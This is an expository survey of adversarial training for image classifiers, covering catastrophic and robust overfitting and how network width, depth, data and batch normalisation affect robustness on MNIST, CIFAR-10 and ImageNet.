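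In 2020 researchers began to measure PGD accuracy epoch by epoch during one-step training, and found that the training can fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. With plain FGSM the network first gained some robustness, then lost all of it within a couple of epochs, and ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% under PGD. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, PGD accuracy collapses even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images.

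Starting each FGSM step from a random point inside the budget prevented the collapse and gave 44.0% accuracy under PGD. Lengthening the step from 8 to 10 raised this to 46.1%, but a step of 16 brought the collapse back. FGSM training can therefore produce real robustness, and Wong and his co-authors suggested that the collapse may explain why earlier attempts had failed. Mądry's FGSM-trained networks look like examples of this collapse, with high accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD, though the 2017 figures cover only the finished networks.

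Wong's group thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more diverse, since plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by the full budget too. Training on these less diverse images gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They concluded that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7 reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with the random start. At ε = 10, robust accuracy was again zero even with the random start.

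In one of their runs, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at the collapse, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. This is the onset of the gradient masking that Tramèr's group had described. Adding a penalty for low alignment prevented the collapse, even at ε = 16, though it made FGSM training about three times slower.

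Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting often occur together, but label leaking concerns how a model responds to an attack that uses the true label, while catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks during training. Catastrophic overfitting can occur without pushing accuracy under attack above clean accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report a collapsed network with 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% on FGSM images and 0.0% under ten-step PGD. Checking only for the 2016 anomaly, in which accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, would not have revealed this collapse.

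### What causes the collapse, and whether size matters

Several later explanations also rely on the idea that the network recognises the attack's own pattern. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, divide a one-step perturbation into information about the image and information about the attack. When the collapse occurs, the convolution channels that detect attack information become dominant and suppress the others. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that, during a collapse, FGSM caused most of the misclassified clean images to be classified correctly. This is very close to label leaking as Kurakin's group defined it.

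Zhao and his co-authors compare the perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern planted in training images that later makes a network output a chosen class. They argue that perturbations from a collapsed network contain a pattern specific to each class. But in their measurements, the perturbations of different classes were distinct before the collapse and overlapped completely after it, so any class pattern must be a fairly small part of the perturbation.

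Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an 18-layer network every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to their collapsed values. Along the way, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

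On this account, the weights drift into the degenerate solution because the training loss barely changes, so training neither drives them there nor moves them back. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a sudden rise in FGSM accuracy at the collapse, on training images as well as test images, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Such a rise should lower the training loss considerably, and training would then favour the collapsed weights.

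None of this requires a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse at ε = 10 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Even a small network may therefore have high expressive power in Tramèr's sense.

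Larger networks could still collapse more readily. *ZeroGrad* (2021) tests a method that prevents the collapse by ignoring the smallest gradient values when building the attack. WideResNet-34-10 needed a stronger setting of this method than an 18-layer network did, and the paper suggests that wider networks are more vulnerable because they have more filters. This remains a hypothesis because the two networks differ in depth as well as width. The analyses by Pan and by Zhao's group used 18-layer networks, so they do not test it.

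If the hypothesis is right, one-step training can distort a comparison of network sizes in either direction. An FGSM test makes a large network that has collapsed look more robust than it is. On a PGD test, the same network scores near zero and looks worse than a small network that did not collapse, even if the large one would have been more robust after training on PGD.

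## MNIST, 2017: small networks that learn nothing under a strong attack

Kurakin's group guessed in 2016 that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger networks. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained a simple MNIST network at several widths on PGD examples. The wide versions became robust, but the narrowest predicted the same digit for every image.

### One network at five widths

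The smallest network has two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. After each convolution, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which shrinks the 28 × 28 image to 14 × 14 and then to 7 × 7. Mądry's group repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units until there were 16 times as many of each.

Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, rebuilt this series with 5 × 5 filters. With that filter size, the smallest network has 52 parameters in the first convolution, 204 in the second, 12,608 in the hidden layer and 650 in the output layer. The totals are:

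| Width | Filters | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 64 | 13,514 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 128 | 52,506 |
| 4 | 8 and 16 | 256 | 206,954 |
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 512 | 821,706 |
| 16 | 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3,274,634 |

Mądry's group trained separate networks at each width on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images, with ε = 0.3 for the attacks. They published the results as curves, without exact figures. Among networks trained on clean images, wider ones resisted one-step attacks better, especially at smaller ε. With PGD training, larger networks reached a lower final loss on attacked images.

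Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, repeated the series and reported accuracies. After ordinary training, the width-1 network scored 98.25% on clean test images. After PGD training, the networks of width 1 and width 2 both scored 11.35%, on clean and attacked images alike. The width-4 network, also trained with PGD, scored 98.15% on clean images and 91.38% under PGD attack.

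The 11.35% accuracy shows that the collapsed networks label every image "1", since exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s. No attack can lower the accuracy of a network that gives every image the same label.

### Why a constant answer can have the lower loss

The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. A network that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, with or without an attack. It can lower this loss very slightly by matching its probabilities to the share of each digit in the training set. The most common digit in the training set is 1, which explains why the network always answers 1.

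A network that uses the pixels can do much worse than this under attack. Suppose it gets half the attacked images right with p = 0.99, while on the other half the attack pushes p down to 0.001. Its average loss is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 6.91 = 3.46

At these confidence levels, the network would need to classify about two-thirds of the attacked images correctly to have a lower loss than the constant answer. This threshold depends on confidence, because a less confident network would lose less on its errors. But training only to lower the loss under attack can favour a useless classifier over one that is right half the time.

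Mądry's group attributed the failure to limited capacity, arguing that a small network has to sacrifice accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. To show why a robust boundary is harder to represent, they drew two sets of points that a straight line can separate. Each point sits in a square of permitted changes, and the line cuts through some of these squares.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that a linear classifier collapses in a similar way. Once ε is large enough, the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which makes the classifier constant. This happens because larger weights increase the damage an attack can do as well as the classifier's scores. The proof does not cover deep networks, and ε = 0.3 is not too large for MNIST itself, since wider networks learn at that strength. The small networks may have collapsed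 because they cannot represent a robust classifier, or because training failed to find one that they can represent.

### What the widest network learned

The width-16 network has the same dimensions as the main MNIST model from Mądry's group. That model was trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% under the training attack, and 89.3% under the strongest attack listed, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a later method, was close to that last figure.

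The group found that the network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Each of these filters acts as a threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, an attack that raises a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output. Thresholding suits MNIST because its digits are nearly black and white.

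These thresholds also caused a measurement error. The first version of the paper reported that the model resisted quite large changes in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. An ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, which can move them across a threshold. But the filter's output is flat below the threshold, so PGD cannot detect from the gradient that a larger change would work. In a later version, Mądry's group warned that PGD overestimated this robustness, probably because the filters masked the gradient. An attack that does not use gradients showed that the model was much more brittle than PGD had indicated, though still more robust than an ordinary network.

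The filters also cast some doubt on the capacity explanation, because the width-2 network collapsed even though its first layer has four filters, enough for all three thresholds. But thresholds alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry's group built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

### Pruning a network that has already learned

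Ye's group made small robust networks by pruning large ones. During PGD training, they repeatedly picked the filters with the largest weights and used a penalty to pull the network towards a version containing only those filters. They cut every layer by the same ratio, so a width-8 network pruned to width 1 keeps 2 filters in one layer and 4 in another.

The table compares PGD training from scratch with the most robust pruned network at each width. Each pair gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under PGD at ε = 0.3.

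| Width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a wider network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 |
| 16 | 99.02 / 94.65 | – |

A network with 2 and 4 filters can therefore represent a classifier that resists PGD on 92% of test images. Such a classifier almost certainly has a lower loss than the constant answer, so the collapse at these widths is a failure of training. The classifier gets about 8% of attacked images wrong, and if its loss on the rest is close to zero, its loss on each error would have to be about 29 for its average to match the constant answer's 2.30.

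The pruned networks' reported accuracy may be somewhat too high, because PGD can miss adversarial examples on MNIST. When Liu and colleagues trained the width-16 network at the larger budget of ε = 0.4, its error rate was 8.6% under PGD and 19.6% under the gradient-free Square Attack. But when Ye's group also attacked the pruned width-1 network with adversarial images made on other networks, its accuracy stayed above 93%. If the network were mainly masking its gradients, these images would probably have lowered its accuracy more than direct attacks did.

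The large network has to learn before pruning can help. Pruning the collapsed width-2 network to width 1 gave another collapsed network.

### Training the small network from scratch

Ye's group also tried to train the width-1 network directly, using seven ways of choosing its initial weights and three optimisers. They ran each of the 21 combinations ten times. Nineteen combinations averaged exactly 11.35% accuracy, which suggests that every run in those nineteen collapsed.

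The other two combinations did better. With the Adam optimiser and one common initialisation, one of ten runs succeeded, and average accuracy was 19.68% on clean images and 19.02% under PGD. If the other nine runs scored 11.35% on both measures, the successful run must have reached about 95% clean and 88% under PGD. The width-1 network pruned from width 16 scored similarly, at 96.19% and 87.79%.

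With Adam and weights drawn from a uniform distribution, the averages were 78.86% and 70.47%. At most two of those ten runs can have collapsed, because if three had, the other seven would have to average more than 100% on clean images. Ye's group concluded that training such a small network from scratch is extremely difficult, but the averages suggest that it usually worked with this combination.

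The group tested whether small networks fail because they lack the starting weights of a larger one. They gave small networks initial weights from wider networks and trained them on PGD examples without pruning. The width-1 network always collapsed. The width-2 network collapsed with weights from the width-4 and width-16 networks, but with weights from the width-8 network it reached 97.36% accuracy on clean images and 90.19% under PGD. Inheriting weights therefore did not reliably prevent collapse, though the successful width-2 network is another case of a small network becoming robust without pruning.

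Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why width matters to training. An untrained network gives nearly equal probabilities to all ten digits. In their MNIST experiments, the average loss under attack at random weights was 2.34 for ε = 0.3, so training starts very close to the constant answer. With large attack budgets, the early gradients are small and the weights leave this region slowly.

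Narrow networks also risk losing a whole layer. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every image. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units because an attack can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive no information about the image, the earlier layers receive no gradient, and the network is stuck giving the same answer for every image. This is more likely in a layer with 2 filters than in one with 32.

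As a remedy, Liu's group proposed starting with ε = 0 and raising it gradually. On the width-16 network with a final ε of 0.4, this lowered the error rate under PGD from 8.6% to 6.6%. That network could already learn with a fixed ε, so the result does not show that a gradual increase prevents collapse. Liu's group argued that small networks need the gradual increase too, because these networks often have robust solutions that training with a fixed ε fails to find.

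### Changing the objective

Kim and Wang changed the training loss instead. Their method limits the attack on each image so that the probability of the true label stays above a chosen threshold, c. If a PGD step pushes the probability below c, the method undoes that step and stops. It does not alter images whose true label already has a probability below c.

With c = 0.7, an image that the network classifies confidently when clean has a loss of at most −ln 0.7, or 0.36, under attack. The constant answer still has a loss of 2.30, so a network that does well on clean images always has a lower loss, however badly it would do against a full attack.

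Kim and Wang tested thresholds c from 0 to 0.9 on the series of networks and on an added network half as wide as the smallest, with 1 and 2 filters. Only the added network collapsed, and only at c = 0. The networks of widths 1 and 2, which had collapsed in ordinary PGD training, did not collapse at any threshold.

At c = 0, the attack never stops early, and the only change from ordinary PGD training is that the network sees clean versions of the images it misclassifies. A network that labels every image "1" misclassifies almost nine in ten, so it would train mostly on clean images and could learn to predict other digits.

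This is weaker evidence about capacity than the pruning results, because a network can avoid collapse without becoming very robust. The method deliberately lets a small network misclassify some attacked images, and Kim and Wang regarded it as a way to cope with limited capacity. They also trained every network on clean images first, a step that Mądry's group did not describe and that may have helped prevent the collapse.

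### The effect of size that remains

Width still makes some difference once training works. Among the pruned MNIST networks, accuracy under PGD rises from 92.16% at width 1 to 95.44% at width 8, a gain of about three points with 61 times as many parameters. Networks trained from scratch go from 11.35% at width 2 to 91.38% at width 4, but the task requires far less capacity than that jump suggests.

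Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give a theoretical reason to expect a gradual benefit from larger networks. They proved that if the classes are far enough apart that the ideal classifier never changes its answer within ε of an image, then the best possible classifier for clean images is also the best under attack. A larger network can come closer to that ideal, so it should do better on both clean and attacked images, whether training is standard or adversarial. In their MNIST experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, clean error after PGD training fell as the number of hidden units grew. They used small attack budgets to keep the classes apart, so these runs do not test the collapse at ε = 0.3.

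The effect of width that remained after pruning was larger on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network at full width and at one-sixteenth width. Under PGD at ε = 8, the full-width network had 49.31% accuracy and the narrow one had 34.40%. Pruning raised the narrow network's accuracy to 38.01% at best. Although pruning may not find the best possible narrow network, it closed only about a quarter of the gap here, whereas it had nearly closed the gap on MNIST.

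## CIFAR-10, 2017: a network ten times wider

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues widened a small CIFAR-10 network tenfold and gained only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, though the wider network fit the attacked training images far better. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, Ye's group later cut an 18-layer network to one-sixteenth of its width and lost about 15 points.

### The two networks

The "simple" and wide networks are both residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The simple network has 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three groups of blocks. The wide one has 160, 320 and 640, which gives it roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

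The group trained both networks on clean images and, separately, on images attacked by seven-step PGD at ε = 8. (It also trained both on FGSM images, which left them with no robustness to PGD.) Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the loss is the average on the kind of images used for training.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 0.00357 |
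| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.00371 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

Extra width alone did not make the network robust to PGD. With ordinary training, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 3.5%, which is still below the 10% that random guessing would give.

With PGD training, width helped much more on clean images than on attacked ones. The clean error fell from 20.6% to 12.7%, while the error under PGD attack fell only from 56.3% to 54.2%. Kurakin's accuracy ratio, which divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52.

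The clearest benefit of the wider network was a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Switching from ordinary to PGD training lowered it by 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 in the wide one. This fits the group's view that a small network has to give up clean accuracy to gain any robustness, but it is much weaker evidence that a wide network is more robust on new images.

The 2.1-point gain is also uncertain, because the group compared only two sizes and did not report how much results vary between training runs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a second wide network by the same method for *cifar10 challenge*, a public contest to attack the network. It scored 47.04% under PGD-20, 1.2 points above the wide network in the table. This difference gives some idea of the variation between runs, and it is more than half the size of the apparent gain from width.

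The attack was weak by later standards too. Ten random restarts of PGD-20 lowered the contest network's accuracy to 45.21%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. Croce and Hein did not test the simple network, so their results don't show whether extra width still improves accuracy under a stronger attack.

The wide network's robustness seems to be real. It scored 64.2% when Mądry's group attacked it with seven-step PGD images made on a separately trained copy, and 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. As with Ye's pruned MNIST network, this is evidence against gradient masking.

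### A near-perfect fit to the training images

Since the loss is −ln p, an average loss of 1.11 corresponds to a typical p (the probability given to the true class) of e^(−1.11), or about 0.33, and a loss of 0.0218 to about 0.98. (These are geometric means, so individual images can differ a lot.)

The wide network's loss also limits how many attacked training images it can have got wrong. An image is misclassified only if p is at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693. The share of errors is therefore at most

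0.0218 / 0.693 ≈ 3.1%

The wide network classified at least 97% of attacked training images correctly but only 50.0% of test images under the same seven-step attack, a robust generalisation gap of at least 47 points. The simple network's gap was probably much smaller, since it had not fitted its attacked training images well.

The losses are the experiment's best evidence that adversarial training uses more capacity. With ordinary training, the simple network fitted clean images as closely as the wide one did, so it was large enough for the ordinary task. It could not fit attacked images that closely, but the wide network nearly could. But as with the small MNIST networks, the simple network's high loss may be partly due to a failure of training.

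Mądry and colleagues expected even larger networks to improve their CIFAR-10 results. But a loss of 0.0218 leaves little room for a better fit, so any further gain in robust accuracy would have to come from generalising better to new images.

### Robust learning can need more data

A year later, some of the same researchers proposed that CIFAR-10 might be too small. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a wide residual network that classified every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On MNIST, the same kind of training left only a small gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images.

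To study the cause, they analysed an artificial problem with two classes. An "image" x has d pixel values and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite average images, θ and −θ, with pixel values of about 1 in size, and every pixel also receives random noise:

x = y·θ + σ·noise

Here σ, the size of the noise, is a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in any single pixel is much larger than the signal, but a classifier can add up weak evidence from all the pixels.

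A linear classifier can reach good clean accuracy from one training image by using that image, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new image, the parts that come from θ match and add about d to the score. The noise in the two images is independent and mostly cancels, leaving about σ²√d, a small fraction of d. Schmidt's group proved that this classifier's error is at most 1% with high probability.

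The same classifier is easy to attack. Its d weights are mostly noise of size σ, so an attack can shift the score by about ε·d·σ, and this exceeds the useful score of d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n training images reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The classifier then withstands the attack if

ε · d · σ/√n < d, or n > ε²σ²

Since σ² grows in proportion to √d, the number of images needed grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant multiple of ε²√d images is enough for budgets up to ε = 1/4.

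They also proved that no learning method can succeed with many fewer images. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, the expected error under attack is close to one half, no better than giving every image the same label. In the proof, the attacker has the same training images as the learner. From a few noisy images, the best estimate of θ is small in every pixel, so it fits within the attacker's budget. The attacker subtracts this estimate from images of the positive class and adds it to images of the negative class. The training images then provide no information that a classifier could use to tell the two classes apart.

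This limit applies to networks of any size, so extra width cannot overcome it. A linear classifier is already good enough for robustness here, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from the need for more data, not for a more complex function.

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, and real images are not a fixed picture plus noise, so it does not follow that robust training needs 55 times as many images. Schmidt's group acknowledged that real images might be less noisy, and that knowledge built into a network's design might replace some of the data.

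The number of images needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every pixel is exactly +1 or −1 and matches its class's template slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more images to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and it needs only one training image to become robust. Mądry's MNIST network had learned thresholds of this kind. Schmidt's group found that building thresholds into a network significantly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed to become robust, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

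The group then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These curves show the best result across network sizes and training budgets, so they don't show how data and width interact. But the group used a larger network on SVHN to cope with the larger budgets, which suggests that capacity still matters when data is plentiful.

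### Robust overfitting

The length of training also affects the gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with a similar wide network and measured its robust accuracy throughout training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. Clean accuracy rose by half a point.

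They called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network gets worse only on test images, and it gets worse under the same attack it was trained on.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The group used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point, and an 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as its best result at any point in training (53.3%). Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better.

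Rice and colleagues then varied the width of a 28-layer network. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, but wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy. A network of the usual width, ten times the basic one, peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. Doubling its width raised these figures to 58.2% and 51.2%. Width and training time therefore have different effects, although both let a network fit its training images more closely.

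As width increased, accuracy at the end of training rose, then fell, and rose again once the network was more than about five times the basic width. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls twice.

These results suggest that the 2017 comparison understated the benefit of width. Mądry's wide network had a tiny training loss, so it had probably trained well past its best point. The simple network had not fitted its attacked training images, so it had probably lost much less robust accuracy to overtraining. With early stopping, the wide network might have led by considerably more than 2.1 points. Double descent also suggests this, because a narrow network and one ten times wider could lie on opposite sides of the dip. This is an inference, since neither paper gives a peak robust accuracy for Mądry's simple network.

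Stopping early also helps under stronger attacks. A network from Rice's group scored 53.42% under AutoAttack, more than nine points above Mądry's contest network. Some of that difference may come from size, because the group had reported 58% for this network, the same figure as for its widest model.

### Later explanations

Several later papers describe robust overfitting as memorisation. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how a network could fit every attacked training image without becoming robust. The network returns a training image's stored label for any input within ε of that image, and the answer of an ordinary, non-robust classifier for all other inputs. With N training images of D pixel values each, it needs roughly N × D more parameters than the ordinary classifier, ignoring logarithmic factors. A classifier that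 is robust on new images can need exponentially many parameters in the worst case.

This would explain why a wider network can fit attacked training images much better yet improve little on new ones. Li and Li also proved that adversarial training leads to this kind of memorisation in a two-layer network on artificial data. But real networks must do more than memorise, because Mądry's wide network still resisted PGD on nearly half of the test images.

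Experiments on real images fit a milder version of this account. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that an 18-layer network classified correctly under PGD-20 at its best point in training but not at the end. The final network still classified the clean versions correctly, so it had kept the useful features of these images. It had lost its safety margin around them, which the paper attributes to memorised noise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger perturbation budgets but much weaker at ε = 2.

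Another proposed cause of robust overfitting is the min-max training objective, in which the attack and the network share a single loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that giving them different objectives eliminates robust overfitting. If this holds generally, a shortage of data cannot fully explain the decline in robust accuracy during training, though it could still explain why robust accuracy is low even at its peak.

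Researchers therefore agree on the phenomenon more than on its cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on the amount of data, the complexity of robust classifiers and the dynamics of training. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reviews many remedies that need no extra data, such as giving some training images more weight or smoothing the network's weights.

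Adding data also helps, as Schmidt's group would predict. Rice's group added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the training of its 18-layer network. With early stopping, robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. No other remedy the group tried significantly improved on early stopping alone. This 6.5-point gain, with no change in the network's size, is about three times what Mądry's group got from making its network ten times wider.

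## ImageNet, 2019: from 152 to 638 layers

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so a network has far more to fit and a lack of capacity should be easier to see. In 2019 Xie and Yuille trained residual networks of 152 to 638 layers on PGD images. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, whereas ordinary training gained very little beyond 200. But in the 152-layer network, one change to the training procedure affected robust accuracy four times as much as all the added layers did.

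### A test with random targets

The training attack took 30 steps of size 1 with ε = 16. It was a targeted form of PGD, which picks one of the 1,000 classes at random and lowers the loss for that class, instead of raising the loss for the true one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y_target)) )

The training attack started from the clean image one time in five and otherwise from a random point within the budget. Training lasted 110 epochs on 128 GPUs. For testing, Xie and Yuille ran the same kind of targeted attack for 2,000 steps, always from a random start. This section calls that test PGD-2000.

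The test is thorough because the attack runs for 2,000 steps, but random targets make it easier to pass. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and a small change to a photograph of one breed is usually enough to make it look like a similar breed to the network. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, including that similar breed. If the random target is "teapot", the attack pushes the image towards teapots and may never reach the boundary with the similar breed. The image then counts as robust because the network still classifies it correctly.

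A score of 42% on this test therefore does not mean more robustness than a score of 35% under AutoAttack, which can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes untargeted attacks at ε = 4 as harder to defend against than these targeted ones, even though the targeted attacks have four times the budget. Comparisons between depths are still fair, because every network was evaluated on the same test.

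### Robust accuracy at five depths

The five networks trained only on attacked images. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Layers | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| 338 | 65.4 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| 638 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under PGD-2000 by 2.4 points. With ordinary training, the same extra layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. Each doubling of the depth added roughly two points of accuracy under attack, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

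The contrast is smaller, however, when the gains are measured as a share of the 152-layer network's errors. After ordinary training, that network misclassified 21.1% of clean images, so the 0.5-point gain from added depth removed about 2.4% of its errors. After adversarial training, it misclassified 57.8% of images under attack, so the 2.4-point gain removed about 4.2% of its errors. By this measure, depth still helped adversarial training more, but less than twice as much, compared with about five times as much when measured in points.

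Extra layers made the adversarially trained networks better classifiers in general, as well as more robust. From 152 to 638 layers, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on clean images and 4.5 points under attack. (The paper's text gives the deepest network 68.7% on clean images, while its results table gives 67.2%.) The gap between clean and robust accuracy therefore grew slightly, from 19.9 to 20.5 points, while the accuracy ratio used in the 2016 width test rose from 0.68 to 0.69.

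Xie and Yuille report one network per depth, so the smaller differences between depths in the table are uncertain. Changing the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 images raised the 152-layer network's accuracy to 43.3%, half a point below the 200-layer one. The overall trend is more certain, since the order of the five networks is the same at every attack length. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 points between 500 and 2,000 attack steps, so a longer attack of this kind would probably reduce it little further, though an attack that does not use gradients might.

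The paper suggests that underfitting may explain the trend, since attacked images form a more complex distribution than clean ones and 152 layers may be too few to fit it. Underfitting concerns training images, but all the reported accuracies are for validation images.

Shafahi and colleagues had found the same trend earlier in 2019, at ε = 4. Among their ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, the deeper ones were more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Their method reuses the gradients computed during the attack to update the weights, so adversarial training takes much less computation.

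### Batch normalisation and clean images

Before changing the depth, Xie and Yuille compared ways of training the 152-layer network. They first followed the older practice of training on each clean image and its attacked version in the same batch, with equal weight. When they removed the clean images and left the attacked ones unchanged, accuracy under PGD-2000 rose from 20.9% to 39.2%.

They traced the problem to batch normalisation. Inside a network, each channel (the output of one filter) produces values that can drift to very different scales during training. A batch normalisation layer corrects this by taking a channel's average μ and variance σ² over all the images in the batch and rescaling each value x:

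x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c)

Here c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies x̂ by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. At test time there may be no batch, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² collected during training.

This works well if all the images in a batch are of the same kind. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on clean images and 1.6 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, μ is 1.3, which is too high for the clean images and too low for the attacked ones. The variance is also larger than within either group, because it includes the distance between the two averages.

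Xie and Yuille call their explanation the two-domain hypothesis. It holds that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, although they look the same to a person, and that a network struggles to find one representation for both. They tested it by keeping the clean images and changing only the normalisation. In one version, clean and attacked images passed through the same filters but had separate batch normalisation layers. In another, group normalisation replaced batch normalisation. Group normalisation computes μ and σ² within a single image, over groups of channels, so the other images in the batch have no effect. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

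| Training images and normalisation | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked, shared batch normalisation | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Attacked only, batch normalisation | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Clean and attacked, separate batch normalisation | 64.4 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| Clean and attacked, group normalisation | 67.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 39.0 |

The third row uses the normalisation layers for attacked images. With the layers for clean images, the same filters reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. A classifier in real use could not combine this accuracy with the third row's results, because choosing the right layers requires knowing in advance whether an image has been attacked.

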